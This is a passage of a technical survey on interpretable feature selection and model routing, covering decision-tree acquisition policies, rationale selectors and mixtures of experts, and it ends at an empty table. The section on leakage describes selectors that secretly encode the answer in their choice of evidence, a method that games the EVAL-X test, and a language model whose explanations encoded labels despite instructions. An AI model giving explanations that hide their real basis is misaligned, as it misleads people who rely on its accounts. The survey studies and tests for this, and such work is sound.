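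People still can't read this policy as a rule, because each choice depends on a search through the training data. Huang and colleagues record its choices and train small decision trees to copy them. One tree makes the choice after the first acquisition, another after the second, and so on. Each leaf either specifies a template or ends the process. Software then joins the trees by attaching the next one below every leaf that acquires a feature. Every path through the combined tree ends in a final set of features, so the software can list each set with the rules that lead to it.

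Both parts of this design help. With a similar number of leaves, trees that chose templates scored better than trees that chose single features, and separate trees for each step scored better than one tree for all steps. They also scored better than trees trained directly by reinforcement learning.

The most readable result comes from CUBE, a synthetic dataset with 20 features and eight classes. Each class affects three neighbouring features, and the other 17 contain uniform random noise. Five feature sets cover 99.9% of cases:

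| Share of cases | Rule | Features read |
|---|---|---|
| 51.9% | $-0.004 < x_6 \le 1.043$ and $x_7 > 0.492$ | 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 |
| 29.1% | $-0.004 < x_6 \le 1.043$ and $x_7 \le 0.492$ | 4, 6, 7, 9 |
| 12.4% | $x_6 \le -0.019$ | 5, 6 |
| 6.0% | $x_6 > 1.043$ | 4, 6 |
| 0.5% | $-0.019 < x_6 \le -0.004$ and $x_7 > 0.492$ | 5, 6, 7, 9 |

Under the third rule, the policy reads feature 6 and, if its value is −0.019 or lower, also reads feature 5 before predicting. The noise in this dataset is never negative, so a negative value rules out the classes for which feature 6 is only noise. Classes 4 and 5 are then the most likely, and feature 5 helps to tell them apart. The five rules test only features 6 and 7, and the policy reads about four of the 20 features on average.

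The predictor on CUBE was a single linear layer, which a patient reader could also work through, so this example has no real black box. The predictor for the personality questionnaire is a black box, a network with two layers of 256 units. The task was to sort people into four groups by emotional stability, using as few of the 50 questions as possible, each rated from 1 to 5. People who agreed that they talk to many people at parties (a rating above 3.66) answered ten questions in total, and those who disagreed (2.50 or lower) answered 15. These two rules cover 69.7% of people.

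A psychologist can see from the lists that the four most common sets all contain the same ten questions. The policy personalizes only the few additional questions, which suggests that a fixed short questionnaire might do nearly as well. Schütz and colleagues found that fixed sets performed among the best on three of their datasets. The lists don't show how the network turns the ten answers into a level of emotional stability.

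The predictors can also be decision trees, which avoids the black box. Huang and colleagues did this for a dataset of car engine faults. Their policy reads fuel consumption first. If that is between 7.13 and 13.19 litres per 100 km, the only other input it reads before predicting is the carbon monoxide in the exhaust. This path covers 53.5% of cases. A mechanic can follow both the choice of measurements and the diagnosis.

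### One tree for each occasion

TAFA acquires features for a single prediction, but psychologists often need a forecast every day, based on participants' answers to survey questions. In ecological momentary assessment, people fill in short surveys during their daily lives, often for weeks. Longer surveys may allow better forecasts, but they also make people more likely to answer carelessly or drop out.

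Qu, Kok and colleagues (2026), in *Active Feature Acquisition for Cost-Efficient Temporal Prediction with Reduced Participant Burden*, developed a method called TREACT that decides which questions to ask each day. They wanted a policy that a researcher could explain to an ethics board and an assistant could follow from a printed page. The method distils a neural planner into a series of shallow trees:

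1. The researchers train a teacher, REACT, which comes from Qu, Dinh and colleagues (2026), *Relaxed Efficient Acquisition of Context and Temporal Features*. It picks one set of background questions for everyone to answer at the start. After each survey, a neural planner takes all the answers so far and marks which questions to ask on which later occasions. A second network makes the forecasts. Training minimizes the forecasting loss plus $\lambda$ times the cost of the questions.
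2. They run the teacher on the training participants and list every distinct panel of questions that it chooses. This list is the codebook. The number of possible panels is enormous, but the planner uses only a few, so a small tree can choose among them. Two more options are to skip an occasion and to stop asking questions for good.
3. They fit the first tree to predict, from the background answers, which option the teacher chose for the first occasion.
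4. They run the first tree on the training participants and blank out every answer that it would not have collected. They fit the second tree to what is left, and continue in the same way, with one tree per occasion.
5. They retrain the forecasting network on the panels that the trees choose.

The fourth step prevents a tree from testing an answer that was never collected. For example, the second tree might test whether yesterday's mood score was below 4, when the first tree had not assigned the mood question to some participants. Those participants go down a third branch, marked "NA".

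The way the trees learn has a weakness. The label for each occasion is the panel that the teacher chose after its own earlier questions. If a tree has asked different questions, the teacher might have chosen a different panel, but the label stays the same. Each tree therefore learns to copy decisions that the teacher made with partly different information.

Anyone can follow the finished trees by hand. But only the choice of questions becomes readable, because the neural network still makes every forecast, even when no questions are asked. Qu and colleagues note that a readable predictor could replace the network.

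#### The pointer simulation

Qu and colleagues first tested TREACT on artificial data. Each simulated participant belongs to one of three equally likely groups, and one of four background variables, which they call the pointer, identifies the group. Six items are available on each of eight occasions, but only two affect the outcome, and which two depends on the group. The ideal policy acquires the pointer and then the right two items on each occasion, for a total of $1 + 2 \times 8 = 17$ inputs. A fixed policy that covered all three groups would have to acquire all six items every time, for a total of 48.

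They measured the forecasts by AUROC, the probability that the system scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The neural teacher reached 0.969 at an average cost of 18.42. Trees with at most two levels of questions reached 0.968 at a cost of 18.47, using 22 tests and 11 panels over the eight occasions. Both policies acquired the pointer, almost all of the useful items, and a few useless ones.

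This shows that the distillation can find a pointer rule when one exists, but the problem was easy for a tree, and probably easier than separating real participants would be. Two thresholds on one variable are enough to separate three groups, so a two-level tree can express the ideal rule exactly.

#### The alcohol diaries

The second test used diaries from 204 young adults, who reported each morning whether they had drunk alcohol the day before. The data included 35 background variables, among them personality traits, drinking motives and a score from an alcohol screening test. The daily surveys had 149 items in 31 groups, and the policy had to acquire all the items in a group together, with a penalty of 1 per group. Qu and colleagues cut the diaries, which ran for up to 120 days, into overlapping ten-day windows because the planner can't handle long sequences. They limited the trees to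 three levels of questions so that each would fit legibly on a page.

A representative set of trees had an AUROC of 0.750, which means that the system ranks a drinking day below a non-drinking day a quarter of the time. The average cost was 42.73 per window, compared with 310 for asking every daily question. At the same cost, the trees forecast less well than the neural planner, a loss that Qu and colleagues call modest.

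Over most of the range of costs, the trees did better than random questions and better than Lasso, a linear method that picked one schedule for everyone. The comparison with Lasso doesn't show how much personalizing the questions helped, because Lasso also made its own forecasts, without the neural network. The random policy used the teacher's network, so comparing the trees with it gives better evidence that the choice of questions matters. Qu and colleagues split the data by time, so the results are stronger evidence about later days than about new participants.

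One path through the first tree tests whether a participant scores above 0.12 on a scale of interpersonal affiliation and above 16.50 on the alcohol screening. If both are true, the choice between two panels, P8 and P12, depends on a score for alcohol's effects on self-control. An assistant could apply these rules without a computer. But the tree only copies the planner, so the assistant can't learn from it why the alcohol screening threshold is 16.50 and not 12.

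The trees are more informative as a whole. They leave out roughly half of the 31 groups entirely, including plans to drink, although some participants get questions about plans not to drink. A researcher might find that odd and look into it, which would be much harder with the planner alone. Many of the questions about mood and general experiences go to everyone on the same days. When Qu and colleagues sorted the participants into five clusters by the questions they received, the average costs ranged only from 42.46 to 42.86, so the trees mostly vary which questions people get rather than how many.

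When no training participant reached an "NA" branch, Qu and colleagues filled it with the most common panel from the neighbouring branches. Someone who follows the protocol by hand should know which branches were filled this way, because little data supports them. The costs are also rough, because each group has a single number, even though a question about trauma may be much harder for some people than for others.

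### Readable questions without a written tree

Information Pursuit makes the questions readable but never writes down the rule for choosing them. In Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues (2022), *Interpretable by Design*, the user supplies a list of yes-or-no questions about the input, such as whether a bird has a yellow belly. The program asks the question whose answer it expects to reduce its uncertainty about the label most, then uses the answer to choose the next one. In symbols, after $k$ answers it picks

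$$q_{k+1} = \arg\max_{q}\; I\big(q(X);\, Y \mid \text{the answers so far}\big),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, is the expected fall in the entropy of the label $Y$. The program stops when it has enough evidence to predict.

All possible sequences of questions together form a decision tree, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that "the entire tree is never constructed". A neural model of how questions and labels are related computes only the branch needed for the current input, so branches can be very long. The program used an average of about 199 questions to identify the topic of a *HuffPost* news item, and no computer could store a full tree of that depth.

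The reader therefore gets a transcript of questions and answers for each input instead of one rule for all inputs. The transcript is a sufficient explanation, because two inputs with the same transcript get the same prediction. With 199 questions, though, few inputs will have the same transcript. A nurse can use the clinic's tree to work out in advance which question comes next, but nobody can do that with this program. An auditor also can't check whether it ever skips an important question.

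Information Pursuit is also greedy. In the three-germ example, which germ the patient was exposed to has zero mutual information with the diagnosis at the start, so the program would begin with a test. This matters if each answer costs money, though it may not if questions are free.

In *IP-CRR*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2025) applied the method to written chest X-ray reports. They extracted facts from more than 220,000 reports and reduced them to 520 representative facts, such as "increased bibasilar opacities". A language model, Flan-T5, labels each fact as supported, contradicted or left open by the report. One neural network selects which fact to check next, and another predicts the disease from the answers.

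They measured performance by average precision, which is 1 when every report with the disease ranks above every report without it. For lung opacity, the system reached nearly 0.95 after 30 questions and 0.972 after all of them, close to the 0.984 of a language model fine-tuned for the task. It did much worse than the fine-tuned model on some other findings, scoring 0.468 against 0.641 for pneumonia and 0.578 against 0.992 for calcification of the aorta. A doctor can check each answer against the report, but can't see why the network chose those questions or how it weighed the answers.

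*Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (2025) uses a large language model's probabilities to choose questions. According to the paper, these probabilities are often miscalibrated, meaning they don't match how often things turn out to be true. A bad estimate can then lead to a bad choice of question, and the transcript wouldn't show it.

### Choosing text and parts of images

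The same methods can choose which parts of an image a network receives. Huang and colleagues did this with handwritten digits, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. Small trees, with at most eight leaves per step, chose which of the 256 pixels to pass to a neural predictor. Pictures of the templates show that TAFA mostly selects pixels along the curves and edges that distinguish the digits. The trees are less informative, because a test on one pixel's brightness means little to a reader. Information Pursuit, by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, can use small image patches as its questions, but the neural model chooses the patches.

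For text, the systems described here use neural networks to choose the inputs. Wang and Bilgic adapted a 2016 method by Lei and colleagues in which one network extracts short passages and another classifies the document from them. In the X-ray system of Ge and colleagues, Flan-T5 reads the whole report to answer each question, so the choice of questions doesn't limit its input.

A written rule for choosing passages would have to test something that can be checked before the network reads the text, as the clinic's tree tests age and temperature. For documents, the rule could test the date, the source or the section headings, which a program can check without a network. A rule such as "if the report has a section on earlier scans, pass on that section too" would be as easy to audit as the clinic's tree. A rule about what a passage says would usually need another model to interpret the passage,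 and anyone reading the rule would then have to trust that model, as with the tree that identifies birds.

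## How the choice of evidence can give away the answer

The 2016 method that Wang and Bilgic adapted started a line of research in which the selector and the predictor are both neural networks. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) wanted networks to justify their answers with short extracts from the text, called rationales. If a beer review gives five stars for appearance, the rationale might be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

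Nobody told the selector which words to mark. For a rating $y$ and a prediction $\hat{y}$, Lei and colleagues trained both networks together to minimize

$$(\hat{y} - y)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|,$$

where $z_t$ is 1 if word $t$ is marked and 0 if it isn't. The second term penalizes long rationales and the third penalizes scattered words. The results looked very good. When the networks predicted ratings for appearance, 96.3% of the marked words were in sentences that human annotators had linked to appearance. An attention model, which gives each word a weight instead of removing any, managed 80.6%.

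In 2018, Chen, Song, Wainwright and Jordan published Learning to Explain, or L2X, which selects features from images and tables as well as text. Its selector picks the same number of features for every input and is trained to maximize their mutual information with the label. INVASE, from the same period, lets the number vary and adds a penalty for each feature selected.

These methods are attractive because the predictor receives only the selected evidence, which should mean that its answer is based on that evidence. A reader could then learn why the system gave an answer without understanding either network.

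### Selections that work as a code

The predictor can learn from which features the selector chose, as well as from their values. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained L2X to classify handwritten digits from a single pixel per image, and it was right 96.0% of the time. The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits. The high accuracy came from label encoding, in which the selector identifies the digit from the whole image and signals it through the pixel's position, roughly as if it chose one position for every 3 and another for every 8.

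Even a single selected pixel can carry such a code. Naming one of ten digits takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, and the choice of one pixel among 784 can carry up to $\log_2 784 \approx 9.6$ bits. Jethani and colleagues also proved that the training objective can reward this encoding. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, a selector that picks at most one feature gets the best score under joint training with a penalty per feature.

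A test called EVAL-X detects encoding. It trains a separate predictor on inputs in which each feature has a 50% chance of being hidden. This predictor is trained without the selector, so it can't learn the selector's code. Given the pixels L2X chose, it was right only 11.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. With INVASE's selections, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, accuracy with L2X's selections fell from 75.0% to 54.0%.

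Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, describe how a selector could do the same with movie reviews. A black box classifies the whole review as positive or negative. The selector then marks the first word of a positive review or the first two words of a negative one, and the predictor only has to count them. This system is as accurate as the black box. Its rationales are short and sufficient for the prediction, as Lei and colleagues wanted, but a rationale such as "The" does not explain why the review is positive.

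That code would be easy to notice. With a less obvious code, the selector marks the three most positive words if the black box has classified the review as positive, and the three most negative words otherwise. These rationales would look reasonable to most readers, although the black box still makes the decision. The high scores on the beer reviews don't rule this out, because a selector can determine the rating first and still choose words from the right sentences.

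Jacovi and Goldberg had already identified two such failures. In a "Trojan explanation", the selected text carries information that a reader doesn't notice. A "dominant selector" determines the answer, and the predictor follows it. Zheng and colleagues trace both failures to a selector that nobody understands. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to produce the rationale after the prediction, whereas Zheng and colleagues want the selection to come first and the selector to be understandable, so that people could see that it was determining the answer and reject it.

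They also tested how well people understand two existing selectors for movie reviews. A program replaced one word in a sentence with another of similar meaning, such as "piece" with "slice". Even when the prediction stayed the same, the rationale changed in 33.5% of cases for one selector and 22.6% for the other. For the first selector, over 70% of the changes affected a word other than the replaced one. Graduate students with knowledge of machine learning studied ten real selections and then tried to match rationales to original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, which is close to chance. These results show that the selectors are hard to predict, but the evidence that selectors signal labels comes from experiments like the one with digits.

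### Features that disappear from the explanation

A selector can also hide a guiding feature, such as the type of germ in the three-germ example. Jethani and colleagues describe patients with chest pain. If a patient's troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan helps to predict whether the patient will die. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector trained jointly with its predictor can use the troponin value to choose the scan or the X-ray, then leave troponin out of its selection to avoid the penalty for an extra feature. The predictor can infer the troponin result from the type of image it receives, but a doctor reading the explanation would not learn that troponin mattered.

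Jethani and colleagues tested this on three synthetic datasets with a guiding feature, or switch, of this kind. The switch mattered for every input, but L2X selected it for only 24–62% of inputs, depending on the dataset, and INVASE for 38–47%. In effect, these selectors had learned a small decision tree but often left the feature it split on out of the explanation.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers both hidden labels and hidden switches. A selector encodes if, for some of the panels $S$ and values $a$ that it produces,

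$$P\big(y \mid x_S = a,\; s(x) = S\big) \neq P\big(y \mid x_S = a\big).$$

The right-hand side is the probability of the label given the selected values alone, while the left-hand side also takes into account that the selector chose them. Puli and colleagues imagine a selector that reads a patient's full record and shows the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour if it isn't. Height by itself has nothing to do with pneumonia, but when this selector shows it, the patient probably has pneumonia.

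### Repairs that keep a neural selector

Jethani and colleagues' solution, REAL-X, trains the predictor with features hidden at random, as EVAL-X does, so that the predictor can't adapt to the selector. On the digits, REAL-X was right 93.8% of the time with its own predictor and 86.7% with the separate one. A network that received every pixel reached 97.8%. Two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods on 50 chest X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and the next method had 2.29.

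This stops the predictor from learning a code, but a selector that reads the whole input can still choose evidence that happens to point to the right answer. Puli and colleagues give an example with three coin tosses, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label matches $a$ 90% of the time when $c$ is 1, and matches $b$ 90% of the time when $c$ is 0. The selector shows $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0, and never shows $c$.

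Always predicting the value of $a$ would be right 90% of the time when $a$ matters and 50% when it doesn't, or 70% overall. With this selector, copying the visible value is right 90% of the time, because the selector shows each value only when it matters. The predictor needs no code for this, only to copy what it receives, which it would also learn to do from random masks. Puli and colleagues prove that if a selector may show only one feature, this one gets the best possible score on EVAL-X, even though it conceals $c$.

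*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports an attempt to game the EVAL-X test. The researchers took a model's prediction for each movie review and selected words by how strongly they are associated with that prediction, without examining how the model had reached it. With ten words per review, these "explanations" scored 83.7%, above the cutoff for detecting encoding.

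Puli and colleagues therefore developed a stricter test, STRIPE-X, based on measuring how much the selection reveals beyond the selected values. They prove that it ranks every selector that doesn't encode above every selector that does. Using it, they found that a large language model's explanations of movie-review sentiment encoded the label even when they prompted the model to avoid this.

Researchers disagree about whether REAL-X leaks information. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) calculated the best accuracy a selector could reach without leakage on a small problem with ten yes-or-no features. REAL-X, L2X, INVASE and TabNet all exceeded that limit. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features, although the label depended on all ten. But Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X as free of leakage, and in their tests it always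 selected the switch feature. Both results can be right, because a selector can include an obvious switch and still use other hidden features to pick convenient evidence.

Hide&Seek replaces hidden features with random values to prevent leakage. Older methods usually replace them with zero, which the predictor can easily detect and use as a code. Ellinson and colleagues proved that such methods can gain by hiding a switch with two equally likely settings half of the time, using zero as a signal for one of the settings. INVASE came close to this, selecting the switch for about 51% of inputs, while L2X selected it for about 58% and Hide&Seek for 100%, all as medians over repeated runs. Hide&Seek typically ran in 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE.

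It did less well on real credit-card data with artificial labels. On the three tasks with a switch, 28–39% of the features it selected were irrelevant, though INVASE and REAL-X did about as badly on this measure.

A selector can leak its answer even in an idealized version of Hide&Seek, which either keeps or replaces each feature entirely and draws realistic replacements. Ellinson and colleagues write that leakage is impossible there, but their proof treats the set of selected features as fixed, while a real selector chooses it after reading the input. Suppose the selector has diagnosed a patient from the full record. If the diagnosis is pneumonia, it keeps the patient's height when it is above average and replaces it with a random draw otherwise. If the patient is healthy, it keeps the height only when it is below average. If half of all patients are tall, three quarters of those with pneumonia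 will appear tall and three quarters of the healthy ones will appear short. A predictor that treats tall patients as ill would then be right 75% of the time, although height is irrelevant to the diagnosis and no replacement looks unusual. The experiments showed no sign of such a code, but the random draws don't rule it out.

Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, address another weakness of image explanations: selected pixels may mean little to a person. They found that hiding 80% of the pixels in an even pattern reduced the accuracy of a classifier of small photographs only from 95.79% to 94.56%. Their method, P2P, instead divides each image into about 100 regions that follow the visible shapes, and keeps or hides each region as a whole.

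On photographs of ten kinds of object, P2P was about as accurate (89.53%) as a network that received the whole image (89.36%), while REAL-X reached 83.98%. On average, 47% of the area P2P selected was on the object, compared with 33% for REAL-X and 25% for a random selection. People can therefore see more easily what P2P selected.

But grouping the pixels doesn't prevent the selector from encoding the answer in its choice of regions. A choice to keep or hide each of 100 regions can carry up to 100 bits, and P2P's selector still reads the whole image. Vandenhirtz and Vogt showed that the network's prediction depends strongly on the selected regions, but it would also depend on them if they were used as a code.

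### What a tree's choice can reveal

These repairs all still let the selector base its choice on features it doesn't show, which is the source of leakage. Oosterhuis and colleagues proved that a selector reveals nothing extra about the label or the hidden features if and only if its choice depends solely on the values of the features it selects.

Their method, SUWR, meets this condition by selecting features in steps. It makes its first selection without looking at any feature, bases each later selection only on the values already selected, and never drops a feature once selected. Preventing leakage doesn't have to make predictions worse. On a synthetic dataset with a switch, SUWR's AUROC was 0.810, compared with 0.748 for REAL-X and 0.818 for a predictor that received exactly the relevant features.

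A decision tree already works much the same way, because each test depends only on the results of earlier tests. A tree selector therefore meets the condition if every feature tested on the path to a leaf is in that leaf's panel.

Suppose two patients have the same values for every feature in the panel. If the first patient reached the leaf, the second will get the same result on every test along the path, reach the same leaf and get the same panel. Anyone who knows the values in the panel can therefore work out that the tree would choose it, so learning of the choice adds nothing.

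A reader can check this condition by hand. In the rules that Huang and colleagues found for the CUBE dataset, each rule tests only features that are also in its list of features read, so the choice of panel carries no hidden information. The trees in TREACT also meet the condition because they test only answers that the system has already collected.

The clinic's tree fails the check. It tests age and temperature, but the network receives only an X-ray or a blood panel. The amount that its choice can reveal about the diagnosis has two limits:

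$$I\big(s(X);\, Y\big) \le \log_2 K \qquad \text{and} \qquad I\big(s(X);\, Y\big) \le I\big(X_T;\, Y\big).$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible panels, $T$ is the set of features that the tree tests, and $I$ is mutual information in bits. The first limit holds because a choice among $K$ panels can't carry more than $\log_2 K$ bits. This gives some protection when there are many classes. The choice among CUBE's five panels can carry at most 2.3 bits, while identifying one of eight equally likely classes takes 3 bits. But a yes-or-no label contains at most one bit, so a choice between two panels is enough to reveal it completely.

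The second limit separates a tree from a neural selector. Because the tree's choice depends only on the features it tests, it can't reveal more about the label than those features do. If age and temperature were unrelated to pneumonia, the tree's choice of panel would be too. A neural selector that reads the whole record could diagnose the patient from the X-ray and encode the diagnosis in its choice between the same two panels.

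At the clinic, age and temperature do matter. Of every 100 patients, 60 get a blood panel, and 3 of them have pneumonia. Suppose 30 of the 40 who get an X-ray have pneumonia. Now imagine both machines were broken when the clinic collected its training data, so every X-ray is blank and every blood value is zero. The network can still learn to answer "pneumonia" whenever it receives an X-ray and "no pneumonia" whenever it receives a blood panel. It would make 13 errors per 100 patients (10 with an X-ray and 3 with a blood panel), compared with 33 if it always answered "no pneumonia".

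If the clinic's screen listed "X-ray" as the evidence for a diagnosis, it would be wrong, because all of the network's predictive ability comes from age and temperature. The diagnosis has an entropy of 0.91 bits, and the choice of panel alone provides 0.42 bits of information about it. This would be harder to notice if the machines worked, because the network could combine real findings with what it infers from the choice of panel.

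The clinic can fix this by giving the network the features on each patient's path and listing them with the other evidence. For the 30-year-old, the list would be age, temperature and blood panel. The tree's choice of a blood panel adds no further information, because anyone who knows that the patient is 30 and has a temperature of 36.8 °C can work it out. For the 72-year-old, the list needs only age and the X-ray.

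Even with a complete list, the network might rely on age and temperature and ignore the blood values. The clinic can check for this by swapping test results among patients in the same leaf while leaving age and temperature alone. If the network makes 6 errors per 100 patients with the correct results and 12 with swapped ones, the tests are clearly useful. If it makes 12 with the correct results and 13 with swapped ones, the clinic is spending 520 units to avoid one mistake.

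The second limit protects little if the tree tests the output of another network. Suppose the clinic's tree tested whether a neural network had given the patient a pneumonia score above 0.5. The tree's choice between two panels could then pass on the network's entire yes-or-no diagnosis. The clinic could complete the list of evidence by adding the score, but a doctor reading the list would learn only that a black box had already made the diagnosis.

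## Trees and rules that choose which network answers

In the clinic's second job, every patient has the same full record, and the tree decides which of three networks reads it. In a mixture of experts, by contrast, a gate gives every network, or expert, a weight for each input. If $g_j(x)$ is the weight of expert $j$ and $p_j(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$, the mixture's probability for that answer is

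$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} g_j(x)\, p_j(y \mid x).$$

The weights are never negative and always add up to 1. Suppose the gate gives the three networks weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the 72-year-old, and the networks put the probability of pneumonia at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. The mixture's probability is then 0.63 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.73. A doctor would have to examine the gate and all three networks to find out where that number came from.

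A hard tree with one expert per leaf is a special case. The expert at the patient's leaf has a weight of 1 and the others have 0, so the sum has only one term, and the 72-year-old's probability is 0.9. Only that network has to run, and it alone determines the answer. The disadvantage is a jump at each threshold. A patient who turns 61 moves to a different network, and the diagnosis can change even if nothing else in the record has. A soft gate would shift the weight gradually.

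Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues introduced the mixture of experts in 1991, and in 1994 Jordan and Jacobs arranged the gates in a tree. The gates divide an input's weight among the branches as in Frosst and Hinton's soft tree, but each leaf is a model applied to the input rather than a fixed set of probabilities. Jordan and Jacobs trained the whole tree by expectation-maximization, which alternates between dividing the cases among the experts and refitting the gates and experts. Bertsimas and Peroni note that later hierarchical mixtures kept the soft splits.

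### Fitting a tree to a table of losses

The method that Bertsimas and Peroni propose, Optimal Predictive-Policy Trees, uses hard splits on single features and leaves the experts as they are. It needs only the experts' outputs, so it can include a physics simulator or a commercial model that nobody outside the company can retrain. It works in three steps:

1. Run every model on cases that none of them trained on.
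2. Record the losses in a table with a row for each case and a column for each model. Averages of several models can have columns too.
3. Find the tree with the lowest total loss when all the cases in a leaf use the same column, plus a penalty for each split.

If $L_{ij}$ is the loss of model $j$ on case $i$, and $\tau(x_i)$ is the model that the tree picks for that case, the third step minimizes

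$$\sum_i L_{i,\tau(x_i)} + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of splits}).$$

*Adaptive Forests For Classification* (2025) describes this as a prescription problem, in which the tree prescribes a model much as a doctor prescribes a treatment. A doctor sees only how a patient did on the treatment given, while the table shows how every model did on every case. For any set of splits, the best model for a leaf is therefore the one whose column has the lowest total over the cases in that leaf. The software adjusts the splits and the choice of models together, whereas CART adds one split at a time.

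A simpler approach labels each case with its best model and trains an ordinary tree to predict the label. This invented leaf with three cases shows what can go wrong:

| Case | Loss of model A | Loss of model B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | A |
| 3 | 50 | 3 | B |
| Total | 52 | 7 | |

A gets twice as many labels as B, although B's total loss is far lower. Bertsimas and Peroni found an extreme case when they predicted how far a projectile flies through air. Their three models were a formula that ignores air resistance, a formula that gives an upper limit on the distance with air resistance, and a small neural network. In one leaf of the label-based tree, the upper-limit formula was the best model for 1,664 of 2,805 cases, so the tree chose it. The formula's mean squared error there was about 135,198, compared with 220 for the network.

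With two levels of splits, the label-based tree had an error of 79,344 on new cases, compared with 183 for the tree fitted to the losses and 241 for the network alone. The gap between the two trees shrank as they grew, to 171 against 156 at depth 5. The full table of losses therefore matters most for small trees, which are the ones people can read. It matters less when the models perform similarly, because choosing the wrong one adds little error.

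The tree fitted to the losses first splits on whether the drag coefficient is at most 0.025. This matches the physics, since the first formula is accurate only when drag is negligible. Both formulas had very large average errors (59,098 and 188,949), yet the tree found small regions where they beat the network. Routing can improve on the best single model only if another model is more accurate in some regions.

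The table can also have a column for giving no answer, with a fixed loss $\alpha$ in every row. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, then with $\alpha = 0.1$ a leaf gives no answer unless at least one model is right on about 90% or more of its cases.

The results on real data were more modest:

| Task | Tree fitted to losses | Label-based tree | Boosted trees as selector |
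|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength (squared error, lower is better) | 36.13 | 39.57 | 39.69 |
| Movie-review sentiment (accuracy) | 93.53% | 92.78% | 93.44% |
| Death in hospital, using patient measurements (AUROC) | 0.9235 | 0.9152 | 0.9209 |

These figures are for trees that never reject. On the concrete dataset, the best single model or average had an error of 39.2. The dataset has only about a thousand samples and the table gives no margins of error, so part of the gain could be due to luck. The simplest tree used a random forest for mixes with at least 357.5 kg of cement per cubic metre and boosted trees for the rest. It never chose linear regression, the only readable model available.

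For movie reviews, the trees chose between BERT, a neural language model that was right 92.8% of the time by itself, and two simpler models that add up evidence from the words. The researchers considered tests of properties such as a review's length, but the trees never used them. The best trees tested only the models' own scores. One used BERT whenever its score was below 0.012 or above 0.992, and otherwise tested the simpler models' scores. This tree shows that BERT answers when it is confident, but not which kinds of review make it unsure. It also saves no computing on BERT, because BERT has to score a review before the tree can decide whether to use it.

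On the hospital data, without rejection, a tree that tested only measurements such as age and blood pressure reached 0.9235, the same as a tree that could also test the models' scores. With rejection, the scores helped a little. The tree that had them reached 0.9478 while rejecting 18.8% of patients, and the tree without them reached 0.9476 while rejecting 21.8%. The tree without the scores rejected more patients, but it gives a doctor a rule with clinical meaning. For example, it rejects elderly patients with low blood pressure and glucose above 102.5 mg/dL, for whom none of the models did well enough.

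### Readable experts behind a weighted gate

The opposite design has readable experts and a soft gate. Chatterjee, Dey and Bose (2026), in *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning*, combine three kinds of expert. One is a decision tree with two or three levels, one is a linear support vector machine, which separates classes with a flat boundary, and one is quadratic discriminant analysis, which fits a bell-shaped cloud to each class. The gate is

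$$g_j(x) = \frac{\exp(x \cdot \theta_j)}{\sum_k \exp(x \cdot \theta_k)},$$

where $\theta_j$ is a list with one weight per feature and a constant.

Comparing two experts' weights amounts to an oblique split on $x \cdot (\theta_j - \theta_k)$. A patient reader could work through the gate for the iris data, which have four flower measurements. The census data, used to predict income, have 103 features, so a gate for three experts needs 208 independent parameters, far too many for a reader to take in.

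The mixture also averages its experts' outputs. Chatterjee and colleagues measure how often each expert is "used" by counting the cases in which it has the largest weight, but the other experts still contribute to those answers. A reader who looks only at the leading expert could therefore miss part of the reason for an answer. Readers can understand the whole decision only when there are few features and they follow every expert with substantial weight.

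The new mixture was about as accurate as a similar, older mixture made only of decision trees. On eight real datasets, the better version of the new mixture scored between 73% and 95%, and the better version of the older one scored between 72% and 94%. A random forest did better than the new mixture on some tasks, such as telling mines from rocks by sonar (80% against 73%), and worse on the census data (79% against 85%).

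The scoring favours the new mixture in one respect: if an expert leads in more than 90% of cases, Chatterjee and colleagues also train it alone and report whichever accuracy is higher. The support vector machine led in 90.2% of census cases, so the reported accuracy of 85% may belong to that machine alone. This could help readers, because one readable model is simpler than a mixture. The researchers suggest tree-shaped gates as future work, which would make the choice of expert easier to follow.

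### Trees that pick a robot's skills

A robot arm needs new motor commands many times a second, and a small tree has too few leaves to produce them all. In *SkillTree*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) instead have the tree choose among a few skills, such as a movement that helps to open a microwave. A single neural controller carries out the chosen skill, and it behaves differently for each one, so the tree in effect chooses among several controllers.

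The system learns in three stages. First, the software cuts recordings of a robot at work into short segments. A network summarises each segment as a list of numbers, then replaces it with the closest entry in a codebook of 8 or 16 skills. The controller learns to reproduce the recorded movements from the robot's current state and the codebook entry. Second, a soft tree learns by trial and error which skill to choose every few steps. Third, CART fits a hard tree with 64 leaves to the soft tree's choices in 1,000 recorded attempts.

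Wen and colleagues tested the system on four simulated tasks, each made up of several subtasks. The first two are in a kitchen, the third involves a drawer, a slider and lights, and the fourth is tidying an office. The table shows the average number of subtasks completed:

| Task | Neural selector, unrestricted skills | Neural selector, codebook | Hard tree, copied from all attempts | Hard tree, copied from better attempts |
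|---|---|---|---|---|
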